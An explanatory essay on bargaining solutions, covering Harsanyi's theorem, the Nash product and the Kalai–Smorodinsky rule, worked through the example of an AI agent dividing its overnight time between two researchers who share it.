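# Bargaining Solutions for an AI That Serves Several Principals

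## Why the Pareto principle leaves a choice open

A bargaining solution is a rule for choosing one outcome when several parties can all gain by cooperating but disagree about how to divide the gain. Economists developed the modern theory of these rules from 1950 onwards, with employers and unions or two trading states in mind. The rules also apply to an artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts on behalf of several principals (people, companies, other groups or states) at once, because it can rarely do what is best for all of them.

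Suppose two researchers, Mira and Tom, share one AI agent overnight, and each has more work for it than it can finish by morning. The agent could spend the whole night on Mira's jobs, the whole night on Tom's, or divide the hours in any proportion. As long as it is never idle, it can finish more of one researcher's work only by finishing less of the other's. Every such division is therefore Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other plan would make one principal better off without making another worse off. The Pareto principle requires the AI to choose a Pareto-optimal plan, which rules out idle hours but doesn't determine how to divide the agent's time between Mira and Tom.

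In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) ran a larger version of this case, in which 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight AI budget too small for all their jobs. With Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, a single agent that served everyone achieved 64% of the best attainable result. Teams in which each researcher had a separate agent achieved 30%, even though the agents could message one another. The best attainable result was well defined only because the experimenters had given every job a priority on one common scale. Principals outside an experiment usually have no such scale, and much of bargaining theory is about how to choose without one.

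### Utility functions and the feasible set

Bargaining theory represents a principal's preferences by a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome and to each gamble over outcomes. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) show how to build one in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. In their example, a person likes bananas most, strawberries less and coconuts least. The banana gets utility 1 and the coconut gets utility 0. The strawberry's utility is the probability *s* at which the person is indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a gamble that yields a banana with probability *s* and a coconut otherwise. If the person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, which are consistency conditions on choices between gambles, then the utility of any gamble equals its expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each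 multiplied by that outcome's probability.

Other endpoints would have worked equally well. Nash (1950) points out in *The Bargaining Problem* that if *u* is a satisfactory utility function, then so is *au* + *b* for any positive *a*. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise have different zeros and different-sized degrees but record the same temperatures. The zero and the unit of a utility function are therefore conventions. Because Mira's numbers come only from her gambles and Tom's only from his, a unit on her scale has no fixed relation to a unit on his.

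A policy for the AI specifies what it will do after anything it might observe. Each policy gives Mira one expected utility and Tom another, so it corresponds to a point on a graph with her utility on one axis and his on the other. The feasible set contains every point the AI could bring about, and the Pareto frontier is the set of Pareto-optimal points within it. Bargaining also depends on the disagreement point, which gives the principals' utilities if they reach no agreement. Nash set it at zero for both parties, which is always permissible because the zero of each utility scale is arbitrary. This fixes the zero of each scale but not its unit.

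The theory normally assumes that the feasible set is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Randomising between policies guarantees this. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, let an AI draw one of several policies at the start, with chosen probabilities, and follow it from then on. If it follows policy A with probability *p* and policy B otherwise, each principal's expected utility is *p* times their utility from A plus (1 − *p*) times their utility from B. As *p* goes from 0 to 1, the point representing these expected utilities moves along the straight line from B to A.

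Lotteries make a large difference when a job cannot be divided. Suppose the AI can run only one long experiment, Mira's or Tom's, and each gives utility 1 to its owner and 0 to the other person. Without a lottery, the only efficient points are (1, 0) and (0, 1). With one, the AI can also reach any point on the line between them, such as (0.5, 0.5) or (0.9, 0.1). All of these points are Pareto-optimal, so the lottery lets the AI compromise but also adds options that the Pareto principle does not rank against each other.

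### Mira and Tom divide the night

From now on, the agent's time is divisible. Mira gets a share *x* of the night, between 0 and 1, and Tom gets the rest. Mira's utility is *x*, so every extra hour is worth the same to her. Tom's utility is √(1 − *x*), so each extra hour is worth less to him than the one before. If they fail to agree, the agent works for neither, and both get utility 0.

With Mira's utility on the horizontal axis and Tom's on the vertical, the frontier starts at (0, 1), where Tom has the whole night. It falls gently at first and then more and more steeply, passes through (0.75, 0.5), and ends at (1, 0), where Mira has the whole night. The curve bulges away from the disagreement point at the origin. Giving Mira the first three quarters of the night lowers Tom's utility from 1 to 0.5, and giving her the last quarter lowers it to 0.

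The points below the curve come from idle hours or from lotteries. Tossing a coin for the whole night gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5. Dividing the night evenly gives Mira the same 0.5 and Tom about 0.71, so the Pareto principle rules out the coin. The principle still allows Mira to take the whole night, although Tom then gets no more than he would without any agreement. It also does not favour the even division over that one, because switching from either to the other makes one of them worse off.

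### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to narrow the choice considerably. Greaves sets out its three conditions in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. First, each individual's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. Second, so does an overall ranking, which here is the ranking the AI acts on. Third, the overall ranking respects the Pareto principle for lotteries: if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. If these conditions hold, the overall ranking orders lotteries by a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities. The weights in that sum are called the welfare weights.

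The proof in Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's paper needs little more than a coin. Write *V*(*a*, *b*) for the overall value of an outcome that is worth *a* to Mira and *b* to Tom, and let *V*(0, 0) be 0. Now compare two lotteries. In one, a fair coin decides whether both of them get their good outcome or neither does. In the other, the coin decides which of them gets it while the other gets 0. Mira has an even chance of *a* either way, and Tom has an even chance of *b*, so neither cares which lottery the AI runs. By the Pareto condition the two lotteries must then be equally good overall, which means that

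½*V*(*a*, *b*) + ½*V*(0, 0) = ½*V*(*a*, 0) + ½*V*(0, *b*),

and hence *V*(*a*, *b*) = *V*(*a*, 0) + *V*(0, *b*). It remains to find the two terms on the right. By the way her scale works, an outcome worth *a* to Mira is as good for her as a probability *a* of her best outcome, which is worth 1. If Tom gets 0 regardless, the Pareto condition makes these equally good overall too, so *V*(*a*, 0) = *a* × *V*(1, 0). The same holds for Tom. Calling *V*(1, 0) Mira's weight and *V*(0, 1) Tom's weight gives the weighted sum.

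A critic can object to the step that uses the coin. In the first lottery Mira and Tom do well or badly together, while in the second one of them always does well and the other gets nothing. Someone who values equality of outcomes for its own sake may prefer the first, although neither Mira nor Tom does, and Greaves notes that such a person has a principled reason to reject the Pareto condition for lotteries. The objection seems weaker when the AI's only task is to serve these two principals, because an AI that chose the first lottery for the sake of equality would be acting on a concern that neither of them has.

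The argument also works only if Mira and Tom agree that the coin is fair. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, stresses that the theorem assumes everyone shares the same probabilities. When the theorem applies, the same weights hold in every situation and for every policy. Critch and Russell show that such fixed weights can fail principals whose beliefs differ.

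### Every frontier point has its weights

A separate geometric fact applies to single points on the frontier and doesn't require an overall ranking of lotteries. If the feasible set is convex, we can draw a straight line through any point on its frontier so that the entire set lies on one side. The line's slope gives a pair of weights, and no feasible point has a higher weighted sum of utilities under those weights than the chosen point. Critch and Russell use this fact to show that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities.

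If Mira's weight is 1 and Tom's is λ, the AI maximises *x* + λ√(1 − *x*). Setting the derivative to zero gives √(1 − *x*) = λ/2, or *x* = 1 − λ²/4, for any λ up to 2. Mira gets 0.75 of the night when λ = 1 and 0.36 when λ = 1.6. When λ is 2 or more, she gets nothing. Conversely, any *x* the AI picks is optimal for the weight λ = 2√(1 − *x*).

At the far end, where Mira has the whole night, the formula gives Tom a weight of zero. But if Mira could use only 60% of the night, an AI that gave weight to her alone would be indifferent between giving Tom the remaining hours and letting them go to waste. In *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) prove that a point is Pareto-optimal if and only if one can reach it by maximising a finite sequence of weighted sums, each over the points that tied for best under the previous one. Early weights may be zero, but all of them must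 eventually be positive. In the example, a second round with some weight on Tom gives him the spare hours.

A sensible way of choosing a frontier point need not amount to maximising one fixed weighted sum. The Nash solution, for instance, picks the point with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point. In any single problem that point maximises some weighted sum, but the weights can change from one problem to the next. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, count this against the best-known bargaining solutions, because their choices do not follow from any single overall ranking that satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. Anyone who accepts Harsanyi's conditions has to take that criticism seriously, but someone must still supply the weights before those conditions determine how to split the night.

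### What the weights depend on

Choosing the welfare weights amounts to choosing how to divide the night. Putting a weight of 1.6 on Tom's utility gives Mira a 36% share, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine either number. An unweighted sum, with every weight equal to 1, looks neutral. With the current utility functions, it gives Mira 75% of the night, for a total utility of 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25, compared with 1 if Tom gets the whole night.

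Multiplying Tom's utility function by 2 doesn't change how he ranks outcomes or gambles, and his disagreement utility is still 0. But the AI now maximises *x* + 2√(1 − *x*), which reaches its maximum of 2 when Tom gets the whole night. The old choice totals 0.75 + 1 = 1.75. Mira's share therefore drops from 0.75 to 0 because of a change in notation. Multiplying instead by a number between 0 and 2 can give Mira any share greater than 0 and less than 1. (Adding a constant to Tom's utility changes nothing, since it raises every total equally.) Greaves accordingly holds that a plain sum of utilities from separate individual scales is not well defined. "Equal weights" means something only after someone has specified which unit of Mira's utility equals which unit of Tom's.

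The same gap appears in recent work on AI agents. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that maximises a weighted sum of its users' utilities, subject to rules about authority and privacy, and takes the weights as given. In one of its tests the users' ranks settle the matter, and in another all weights are equal. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) uses an unweighted sum, and notes that any weights can be built into the principals' rewards. In its main example, two hotel owners receive equal profits but differ in patience. The patient owner wants to invest in an expansion at once, the impatient one never wants to, and the unweighted sum is highest if the agent waits two years. Doubling the impatient owner's utilities would lengthen the best wait to three years.

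One remedy is to put everyone's utilities on a standard scale before adding them. The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* proposes agreeing on such a scale for an AI that would act on the preferences of all humanity. Agreement is the hard part, since each method of normalising favours some people over others. Peitler and Schlag derive particular methods from axioms. They add to Harsanyi's conditions limits on which other alternatives may affect a comparison, and anonymity, which means that the overall ranking depends on what the preferences are, not who holds them. The result is a sum in which each person's worst alternative has utility 0 and their best has 1.

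One version of their axioms takes the worst and best from the alternatives currently available, and another takes them from everything possible in the setting. Mira's and Tom's scales already run from 0 to 1 over all the ways to divide the night, so both versions initially choose *x* = 0.75. Suppose the laboratory then reserves a quarter of the night for Mira. The first version stretches both scales to fit the remaining options, and its choice moves to about 0.81, although 0.75 is still available and neither person's preferences have changed. The second version stays at 0.75, but someone has to decide what counts as possible. Both versions also treat the distance from worst to best as equally important for everyone, which is doubtful if Tom's career depends on the night's work and Mira is merely curious.

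Someone who doubts that there are moral facts, as moral error theorists do, can still keep the Pareto principle, because Mira's and Tom's own preferences give each of them reason to accept a change that helps one without hurting the other. Along the frontier those preferences conflict, so this person still needs a way to choose a split and cannot defend it as the one morality requires.

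## The Nash solution

Nash's 1950 rule maximises the product of the principals' gains over disagreement, and it needs no common scale for their utilities. It considers only outcomes that leave nobody worse off than disagreement would. Mira's and Tom's gains equal their utilities, so the AI maximises *x*√(1 − *x*). The derivative is zero when 2(1 − *x*) = *x*, which gives Mira two thirds of the night and Tom one third, with utilities of about 0.667 and 0.577. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) solves the same equations for the European Union and a candidate country negotiating over a tariff.

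Doubling Tom's utility function doubles every product, so the best division stays the same. Under the unweighted sum, Mira lost the whole night when Tom's utility function was doubled.

### Nash's four axioms

Other formulas also pick the same outcome when the units change. Nash argued for the product by listing conditions that a bargaining solution should meet and proving that only the product meets them all.

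Pareto optimality requires the rule to pick a point where neither principal can gain without the other losing. Symmetry requires it to give both principals the same utility whenever swapping their utilities leaves the feasible set and the disagreement point unchanged. Scale invariance requires that changing the units or zero of one principal's utility does not change which outcome the rule picks. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that if the rule picks a point from a set, it still picks that point after other points are removed.

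Nash gave reasons for these conditions. Each party wants as much utility as possible, so two rational parties won't settle for an outcome that both could improve on. Symmetry expresses "equality of bargaining skill". Scale invariance isn't a separate assumption in the paper, because Nash treats a utility function's zero and unit as arbitrary from the start. For independence of irrelevant alternatives, Nash supposes that two people would agree on a fair bargain from a large set of possible bargains. They should then be willing to promise each other not to pursue some of the others. That promise leaves them with a smaller set, and the fair bargain should still be the same.

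Nash wanted to work out what rational bargainers should expect to get. Kıbrıs explains that a bargaining solution can also be read as a recommendation, such as an arbitrator might make. An AI that chooses for Mira and Tom is closer to an arbitrator, so some of the axioms need a different justification. Symmetry becomes a ban on favouring one principal when nothing in the problem distinguishes them. Vartiainen (2012), in *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program*, considers independence of irrelevant alternatives particularly appropriate for an arbitrator, and compares it to a standard consistency condition on one person's choices.

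### Why only the product satisfies them

The proof starts from the point with the largest product. There is only one such point, because if two different points tied, a coin toss between them would give a larger product than either. In the example, this point is (0.667, 0.577).

Dividing Mira's utility by 0.667 and Tom's by 0.577 moves the Nash point to (1, 1), where the product of their utilities is 1. This change of units doesn't affect the outcome, because the Nash solution is scale invariant.

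In the new units, no feasible point has a total utility above 2. To see why, suppose there were one, and call it (1 + *a*, 1 + *b*), with *a* + *b* greater than 0. By running a lottery, the AI could move a small fraction *t* of the way from (1, 1) towards it. The product would then be

(1 + *ta*)(1 + *tb*) = 1 + *t*(*a* + *b*) + *t*²*ab*.

When *t* is small enough, the last term is negligible and the product exceeds 1. But 1 was the largest product available, so no such point exists.

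Next, suppose the AI could reach every pair of utilities that adds up to 2 or less. (Nash used a large square with one side on the line where the total is 2, which also works.) Swapping Mira and Tom leaves this larger set unchanged, so by symmetry they must get equal utilities. By Pareto optimality, the total must be 2. Any rule that satisfies the axioms therefore picks (1, 1).

The last step removes the imaginary points. The real feasible set lies inside the larger one and contains (1, 1), so independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the rule to pick (1, 1) again. Converting back to the original units gives Mira her two thirds of the night. Vartiainen's version of the proof covers any number of principals, with a total of *n* in place of 2.

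### The welfare weights it implies

In the rescaled units, the Nash point has the highest unweighted sum of utilities. In the original units, it maximizes a weighted sum, with a weight of 1/0.667 = 1.5 on Mira's utility and 1/0.577 = 1.73 on Tom's. The weights are always inversely proportional to the gains. Doubling Tom's utility function doubles his gain and halves his weight, so the choice doesn't change.

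The weights can also be understood through percentage changes in utility. At an even split, moving 1% of the night from Tom to Mira would raise her utility by about 2% and lower his by about 1%, so the product would rise. When Mira has two thirds of the night, the same transfer would raise her utility and lower his by about 1.5% each, so the product is at its maximum.

Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, uses this rescaling to defend the product rule. Maximising a sum of utilities requires choosing units, and maximising the utility of the worst-off person also requires choosing a zero for each scale. Garrabrant thinks we have some idea of how much people count and where zero should be, but no idea how to find the units. If everyone counts equally and the disagreement point sets the zeros, some choice of units makes both approaches recommend the Nash solution. In the example, those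 units put the Nash point at (1, 1). No feasible total exceeds 2, so the AI can't raise the sum or lift both people above 1.

The link between the Nash solution and the utilitarian and egalitarian ones is older than this defence. Matveenko, in *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights, and implementation of the Nash bargaining solution*, traces it to work by Lloyd Shapley in 1969 and asks where the weights come from. That seems to me the right question to ask about the defence, because its units depend on the outcome. If the lab bought Tom a faster machine, his gain at the solution could change, and the unit of his utility would change with it. So the argument gives a reason to use the product when we cannot compare Mira's utility with Tom's, but someone who thinks that Tom's work really matters more to him than Mira's does to her has no reason to accept the units.

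### Counting principals and setting exponents

Suppose Mira's manager wants the same jobs finished, and the AI counts the manager as a third principal. Two principals now have utility *x*, so the AI maximises *x* × *x* × √(1 − *x*). Mira's jobs get four fifths of the night and Tom's share falls from a third to a fifth, although the only change is that one more person wants Mira's results.

Giving Mira's gain an exponent of 2 would have had the same effect. In the asymmetric Nash solution, the AI raises each gain to a power before multiplying. If Mira's exponent is *a* and Tom's is *b*, her share is 2*a*/(2*a* + *b*), which is two thirds when the exponents are equal and four fifths when hers is twice his. These are the solutions that remain if we drop Nash's symmetry axiom and keep the others. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, proved that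 applying the symmetric rule to replicated players gives exactly the same solutions.

Exponents can therefore cancel the effect of duplicates. If Mira and her manager each have an exponent of ½ and Tom has 1, the first two factors multiply to *x*, and Mira's jobs get two thirds of the night again. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) relies on this property. It models the decision of a person unsure which moral theory is right as a bargain among the theories. Each theory's exponent is the person's credence in it, so listing one theory twice and dividing the credence between the copies does not change the result.

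When the principals are people or firms, there is no obvious counterpart to a person's credences, so someone has to set the exponents. For example, the AI's contract could specify them, they could match each principal's share of the AI's cost, or every human being could get the same exponent. Without such a rule, a firm could enlarge its share by registering its subsidiaries as principals. It also isn't always clear what counts as a duplicate. If the manager is a separate person who happens to need the same results, halving both exponents means that two people together count for no more than Tom does alone. The axioms don't determine whether that is fair.

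### Concessions and alternating offers

Some economists have tried to derive the product from the way people bargain. In 1930, twenty years before Nash's paper, Frederik Zeuthen proposed a theory of who gives way in a negotiation. Suppose Mira demands 90% of the night and Tom proposes an even split. If Tom gave in, Mira's utility would be 0.9 instead of 0.5, a gain of 0.4. If the talks failed, she would lose the 0.5 she could have had by accepting his proposal. Her ratio of possible gain to possible loss is therefore 0.8. Tom stands to gain 0.39 if Mira gives in and to lose 0.32 if the talks fail, so his ratio is about 1.2. Mira has more to lose relative to what she might gain, so she makes the next concession.

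A little algebra shows that the person with the lower ratio always has the proposal with the smaller product of utilities. Mira's proposal has a product of 0.28 and Tom's 0.35. A series of such small concessions ends at the Nash solution, and Harsanyi (1956), in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*, connected Zeuthen's theory with Nash's. The weak point is the assumption that people follow Zeuthen's rule. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, point out that a single round in which each side either concedes or holds out has three equilibria. Harsanyi needed extra principles of rationality, which they call "semi-cooperative", to select the one that Zeuthen's rule recommends.

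Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model assumes less about how people concede and more about the bargaining procedure. Two parties take turns making offers, with a delay before each counter-offer, until one accepts. Under fairly weak conditions on preferences, the model has exactly one equilibrium in which nobody relies on a threat they would not want to carry out. In that equilibrium, the parties agree on the first offer.

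*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) connected this procedure to Nash's rule. In one of its models, the parties don't mind waiting, but every refusal carries a risk that negotiations break down for good. Suppose the risk is 10% and a breakdown leaves both Mira and Tom with 0. Tom will accept any offer that gives him at least 90% of the utility he would get from his own counter-offer, so Mira offers him exactly 90%. Tom likewise offers Mira 90% of the utility she would get from her counter-offer. Solving the two equations gives Mira 70.1% of the night when she proposes and 63.1% when Tom does.

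Mira's offer gives utilities (*m*, *t*), and Tom's gives (*m*′, *t*′). Since *m*′ = 0.9*m* and *t* = 0.9*t*′, the products *mt* and *m*′*t*′ both equal 0.9*mt*′, so the point with the largest product lies between the two offers. With a breakdown risk of 1%, the offers are 67.0% and 66.3%. As the risk shrinks to zero, both offers approach two thirds, and it no longer matters who makes the first offer.

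Impatience can take the place of the risk of breakdown. If the two parties are equally impatient, the limit is again the symmetric Nash solution, calculated from utilities that represent their attitudes to delay. If one is more impatient, the limit is an asymmetric Nash solution in which each party's exponent is the inverse of their discount rate, the rate at which delay reduces an agreement's value to them. In Vartiainen's simplest case, two people with linear utilities divide a cake, and a person who discounts twice as fast as the other gets a third of it.

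All of this requires that the parties know each other's preferences, can make counter-offers very quickly, and can choose from a fine-grained set of offers. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein show that if two very patient players can divide a dollar only into whole cents, any division can be an equilibrium. With three players, the result fails even for a perfectly divisible cake. In an example they credit to Avner Shaked, any division can be an equilibrium as long as a share loses no more than half its value when agreement is delayed by one round. If one player makes a greedy offer, another rejects it because the players will then switch to a division that gives the rejecting player everything. The Nash limit is restored if players always make the same offers and apply the same standards for accepting, whatever has happened before. Vartiainen adds that this also requires a frontier without kinks.

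This result gives Mira and Tom a practical reason to accept the Nash solution when an AI decides for them, since under the model's assumptions neither could expect to do better by taking back the decision and haggling. But it doesn't show that the division is fair. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein say that their theory has "only peripheral relevance" to what a just agreement is or how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute. For example, patience gets people better terms in a bazaar, but it is hard to see why an AI should reward patience.

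### Why diminishing returns cost Tom time

If Tom's utility were 1 − *x*, mirroring Mira's, the Nash solution would divide the night evenly. Because his utility is the square root of 1 − *x*, he gets a third of the night instead of half. Kıbrıs reports a general theorem by Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler that, under the Nash solution, a party does better when the opponent becomes more averse to risk.

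Tom's curve does describe an aversion to risk. Half the night gives him utility 0.71, so he would rather have half for certain than a 70% chance of the whole night. In the model with breakdowns, this makes him a weak negotiator, because refusing an offer is a gamble and he dislikes gambles. (He would do better if he could pass for someone with a straighter curve.)

Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, find it strange that attitudes to risk should matter when the agreement involves no lottery. Expected utility theory uses a single curve to represent both a person's attitude to risk and how much they value additional amounts. Volij and Winter instead use Menahem Yaari's theory, which separates the two by having people value money linearly and show their caution in how they treat probabilities. Two risk-averse people who divide a sum of money then get the same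 shares however cautious each is. Their attitudes matter only when both like risk, which makes the Nash solution a lottery, and the more cautious party then gets more.

Even within expected utility theory, the effect depends on the kind of risk. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) shows that someone who is more cautious than a rival about all gambles except those that might end in breakdown or something almost as bad can still get better terms than the rival would. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) considers agreements that may leave a party worse off than no deal would have. A cautious party needs better terms to sign such an agreement, so it may benefit from its caution. This could matter when an AI proposes a joint venture that might fail.

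The original theorem is plausible as a prediction about negotiators, but it seems to me partly flawed as advice to an AI. Once Mira and Tom have handed over the decision, neither is going to walk out during the night, and it's unclear why Tom should get fewer hours because he dislikes a gamble that he doesn't face. Diminishing returns are a better reason to give him fewer hours, since a third of the night already gets him 58% of the utility of the whole night. But the same reasoning has an unattractive consequence when the AI divides money between a rich person and a poor one. The first few hundred dollars may matter enormously to the poor person, who can't risk leaving with nothing, while every dollar is worth about the same to the rich person, so the Nash solution gives the poor person less.

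### Options that nobody was going to get

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the most disputed of Nash's axioms. Suppose Mira discovers that her jobs can fill at most two thirds of the night. The Nash solution still gives her two thirds, because that division is still available and had the largest product before. She used to give up a third of the night and now gives up nothing, while Tom still gives up two thirds. He might object that her share should shrink because she can now hope for less. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention an early form of this objection, in which changing the most that a player can get alters the player's "levels of aspiration". The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution was developed from this objection and replaces Nash's condition with a monotonicity axiom.

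On the other hand, Mira was never going to get the last third of the night, so it would be odd for her to lose other hours because she can't use that third. A rule that took hours from her for this reason would also give Tom a motive to have other people's unused options removed from the list before the AI decides.

Readers who side with Tom can still accept another argument for the product, which Vartiainen credits to Terje Lensberg and William Thomson. Suppose a third researcher, Priya, shares the agent, and the AI has found a division for all three. Priya takes her hours and leaves. If Mira and Tom now apply the same rule to what remains, their shares should not change. The product passes this test because, with Priya's gain fixed, maximizing the product of all three gains also maximizes the product of the other two. Lensberg proved that no other rule passes it while also being Pareto-optimal,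 scale-invariant, continuous and independent of the principals' names. Continuity means that small changes in the feasible set never make the choice jump. The argument needs a rule that applies to groups of every size, but a shared AI needs one anyway if its users come and go.

### Differences in what is at stake

Scale invariance stops people from gaining by writing down bigger numbers, but Volij and Winter show that it also makes a rule ignore some real changes in the stakes. In their example, two people divide 50 poker chips, each worth one cent to either of them. Then the rules change, and the second person gets two cents per chip. If utility is linear in money, this doubles the second person's utility from every division, just as a change of units would. A scale-invariant rule must therefore divide the chips as before, even though the second person now has more at stake.

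The forum post *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* considers a much more lopsided case. With the figures from the discussion below the post, Alice and Bob divide 100 tokens, which Alice can exchange for a cent each and Bob for $10 million each. The Nash solution gives them 50 tokens each, so Alice gets 50 cents and Bob gets $500 million less than if he had received all the tokens.

According to the post, the mistake is leaving payments between Alice and Bob out of the feasible set. Bob could take all the tokens and pay Alice for her consent, and both would be better off. With such payments included, the Nash solution maximises the total amount of money and divides it equally, so each gets $500 million. Nash's paper illustrates the same point with a smaller example, in which Bill and Jack barter a handful of goods. The solution gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5, each on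 his own arbitrary scale. If those numbers were dollars and they could also pay each other, they would choose the exchange with the largest total gain, which is 18, and take 9 each.

One commenter on the post objected that half the money is too much for Alice. If both of them could redeem tokens at $10 million, each would also get $500 million, so her poor exchange rate has cost her nothing. The post's author replied that Alice's rate doesn't matter because no sensible joint plan would use it. The billion dollars exists only if both agree, and in that respect their positions are the same. (If Bob had spent money to get his better rate, he should recover it first.) Another commenter thought Alice had no claim to more than $1, the most she could make from the tokens herself, and doubted that anyone can compare different people's utilities. The author answered that prices reveal how much people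 value things. For example, in an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, everyone does best by bidding what the item is worth to them.

I find this convincing as a reason to look for side payments before applying the rule, but it doesn't justify scale invariance in general. Bids show what people are willing to pay, which, as the author concedes, depends on how much money they have. And sometimes people have nothing to pay with. If the night matters far more to Tom than to Mira but he has nothing to offer her, a scale-invariant rule ignores the difference.

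Principals can sometimes trade concessions on different matters. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with two moral theories that also applies to two people. Suppose Mira and Tom disagree about two yes-or-no decisions. Getting her way is worth 19 to Mira on the first and 1 on the second, and the values are reversed for Tom. If the AI takes the decisions one at a time, with each person's worst result as the disagreement point, the Nash solution is a fair coin toss for each decision, and both people can expect a total of 10. If it takes them together, each person gets their way on the decision they care about more, and both get 19. The Nash solution therefore depends on how much Tom cares about one decision compared with the other, but not on how much he cares compared with Mira. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see a problem in the outcome's dependence on which decisions are grouped together,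 because nobody can evaluate all of them at once. An AI that serves the same principals for years could group far more decisions than two people negotiating case by case, but someone would still have to decide how many to include.

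## The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and other rules

Under the Nash solution, an improvement in the AI's options can leave one of its principals worse off. Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to this in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975). Under the rule they proposed, neither of two principals can lose from an improvement that leaves the other's largest possible gain unchanged.

### When better options hurt a principal

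Suppose that one night the agent can follow one of three plans, which give Mira and Tom utilities of (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0). It can also choose among the plans at random or do nothing, which gives (0, 0). The Nash solution is the middle plan, which has the largest product of utilities, 0.5625.

A software update then makes a fourth plan possible, worth (1, 0.7). The feasible set now has corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.7) and (1, 0), and it still contains every point of the old set. Whatever utility Mira insists on, Tom can now get at least as much as before. If she insists on 0.9, for instance, the most he can get rises from 0.3 to 0.73. But the Nash solution moves to the new plan, where the product of their utilities is 0.7, and Tom's utility falls from 0.75 to 0.70.

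There is a case for this move. Before the update, Tom lost three times as much on his scale as Mira gained beyond 0.75, and now he loses less than a third as much as she gains. An arbitrator could reasonably ask him for a small sacrifice that helps her a lot. Tom can answer that he had 0.75 when the agent was less capable, and that the update did nothing to weaken his claim. He also has a practical reason to dislike the rule, because if he had discovered the new plan first, he would have done better to keep quiet about it.

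Kalai and Smorodinsky side with Tom. They replace Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives with individual monotonicity and keep his other three axioms. Individual monotonicity requires that a principal not end up with less when the feasible set grows and the most that each of the others could gain stays the same. Mira's largest possible gain is 1 both before and after the update, so Tom must keep at least 0.75.

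### Equal fractions of the largest possible gain

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the rule that meets these four axioms. It uses the ideal point, which lists the most each principal could get if the others got no less than their disagreement utilities. The solution is the best point at which all principals get the same fraction of their largest possible gain. On a graph, it lies where the straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point leaves the feasible set.

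After the update the ideal point is (1, 1), and on the frontier Tom's utility equals 1 minus 0.3 times Mira's. Equal fractions require *u* = 1 − 0.3*u*, so each of them gets 1/1.3, or about 0.769, instead of 0.75. The AI can achieve this by following the new plan with probability 0.769 and Tom's favourite plan otherwise. Compared with the Nash outcome, Tom gains 0.07 and Mira loses 0.23, so protecting Tom requires a large sacrifice from Mira.

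When Mira and Tom divide the night, the condition is *x* = √(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 0.618. Tom gets 38% of the night, compared with a third under the Nash solution. He would get half if his utility were linear, so his diminishing returns still reduce his share. Kıbrıs notes that the previous section's theorem about risk aversion also holds for this rule.

The rule predates its axioms. According to Roth's *An impossibility result concerning n-person bargaining games* (1979), Howard Raiffa proposed it in 1953 as a way for an impartial arbitrator to settle disputes, and Crott proposed it again in 1971 on the basis of experiments. The philosopher David Gauthier later used a similar rule in a theory of morality. The rule also has some strategic support, since Hervé Moulin designed a game in 1984 whose equilibrium outcomes are the Kalai–Smorodinsky ones.

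### Why two principals get only this rule

The proof for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution starts with a set smaller than the real one and adds points, whereas Nash's proof starts with a larger set and removes them. Mira's and Tom's scales already run from 0 at disagreement to 1 at the ideal point, and scale invariance lets us rescale any other problem to match.

The four-sided set with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.618, 0.618) and (0, 1) stays the same when Mira and Tom are swapped, so by symmetry and Pareto optimality the rule must pick (0.618, 0.618). The real feasible set contains this one and has the same largest possible gain for each person, so by individual monotonicity neither of them can get less in the real set. Since (0.618, 0.618) is on the real frontier, where one person can gain only if the other loses, the rule must pick that point again.

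This argument uses only a weaker form of the axiom, which Roth calls restricted monotonicity. It requires that nobody lose when the feasible set grows and the whole ideal point stays the same. The Nash solution violates even this condition in the software example, where the ideal point was (1, 1) before and after the update.

### Options that nobody would choose

Suppose the laboratory reserves a fifth of the night for Tom, so that Mira can have at most 0.8. None of the rules so far gave her more than that. But her largest possible gain is now 0.8, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires *x*/0.8 = √(1 − *x*), and her share drops from 0.618 to about 0.542. The Nash solution still gives Mira two thirds, because it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives.

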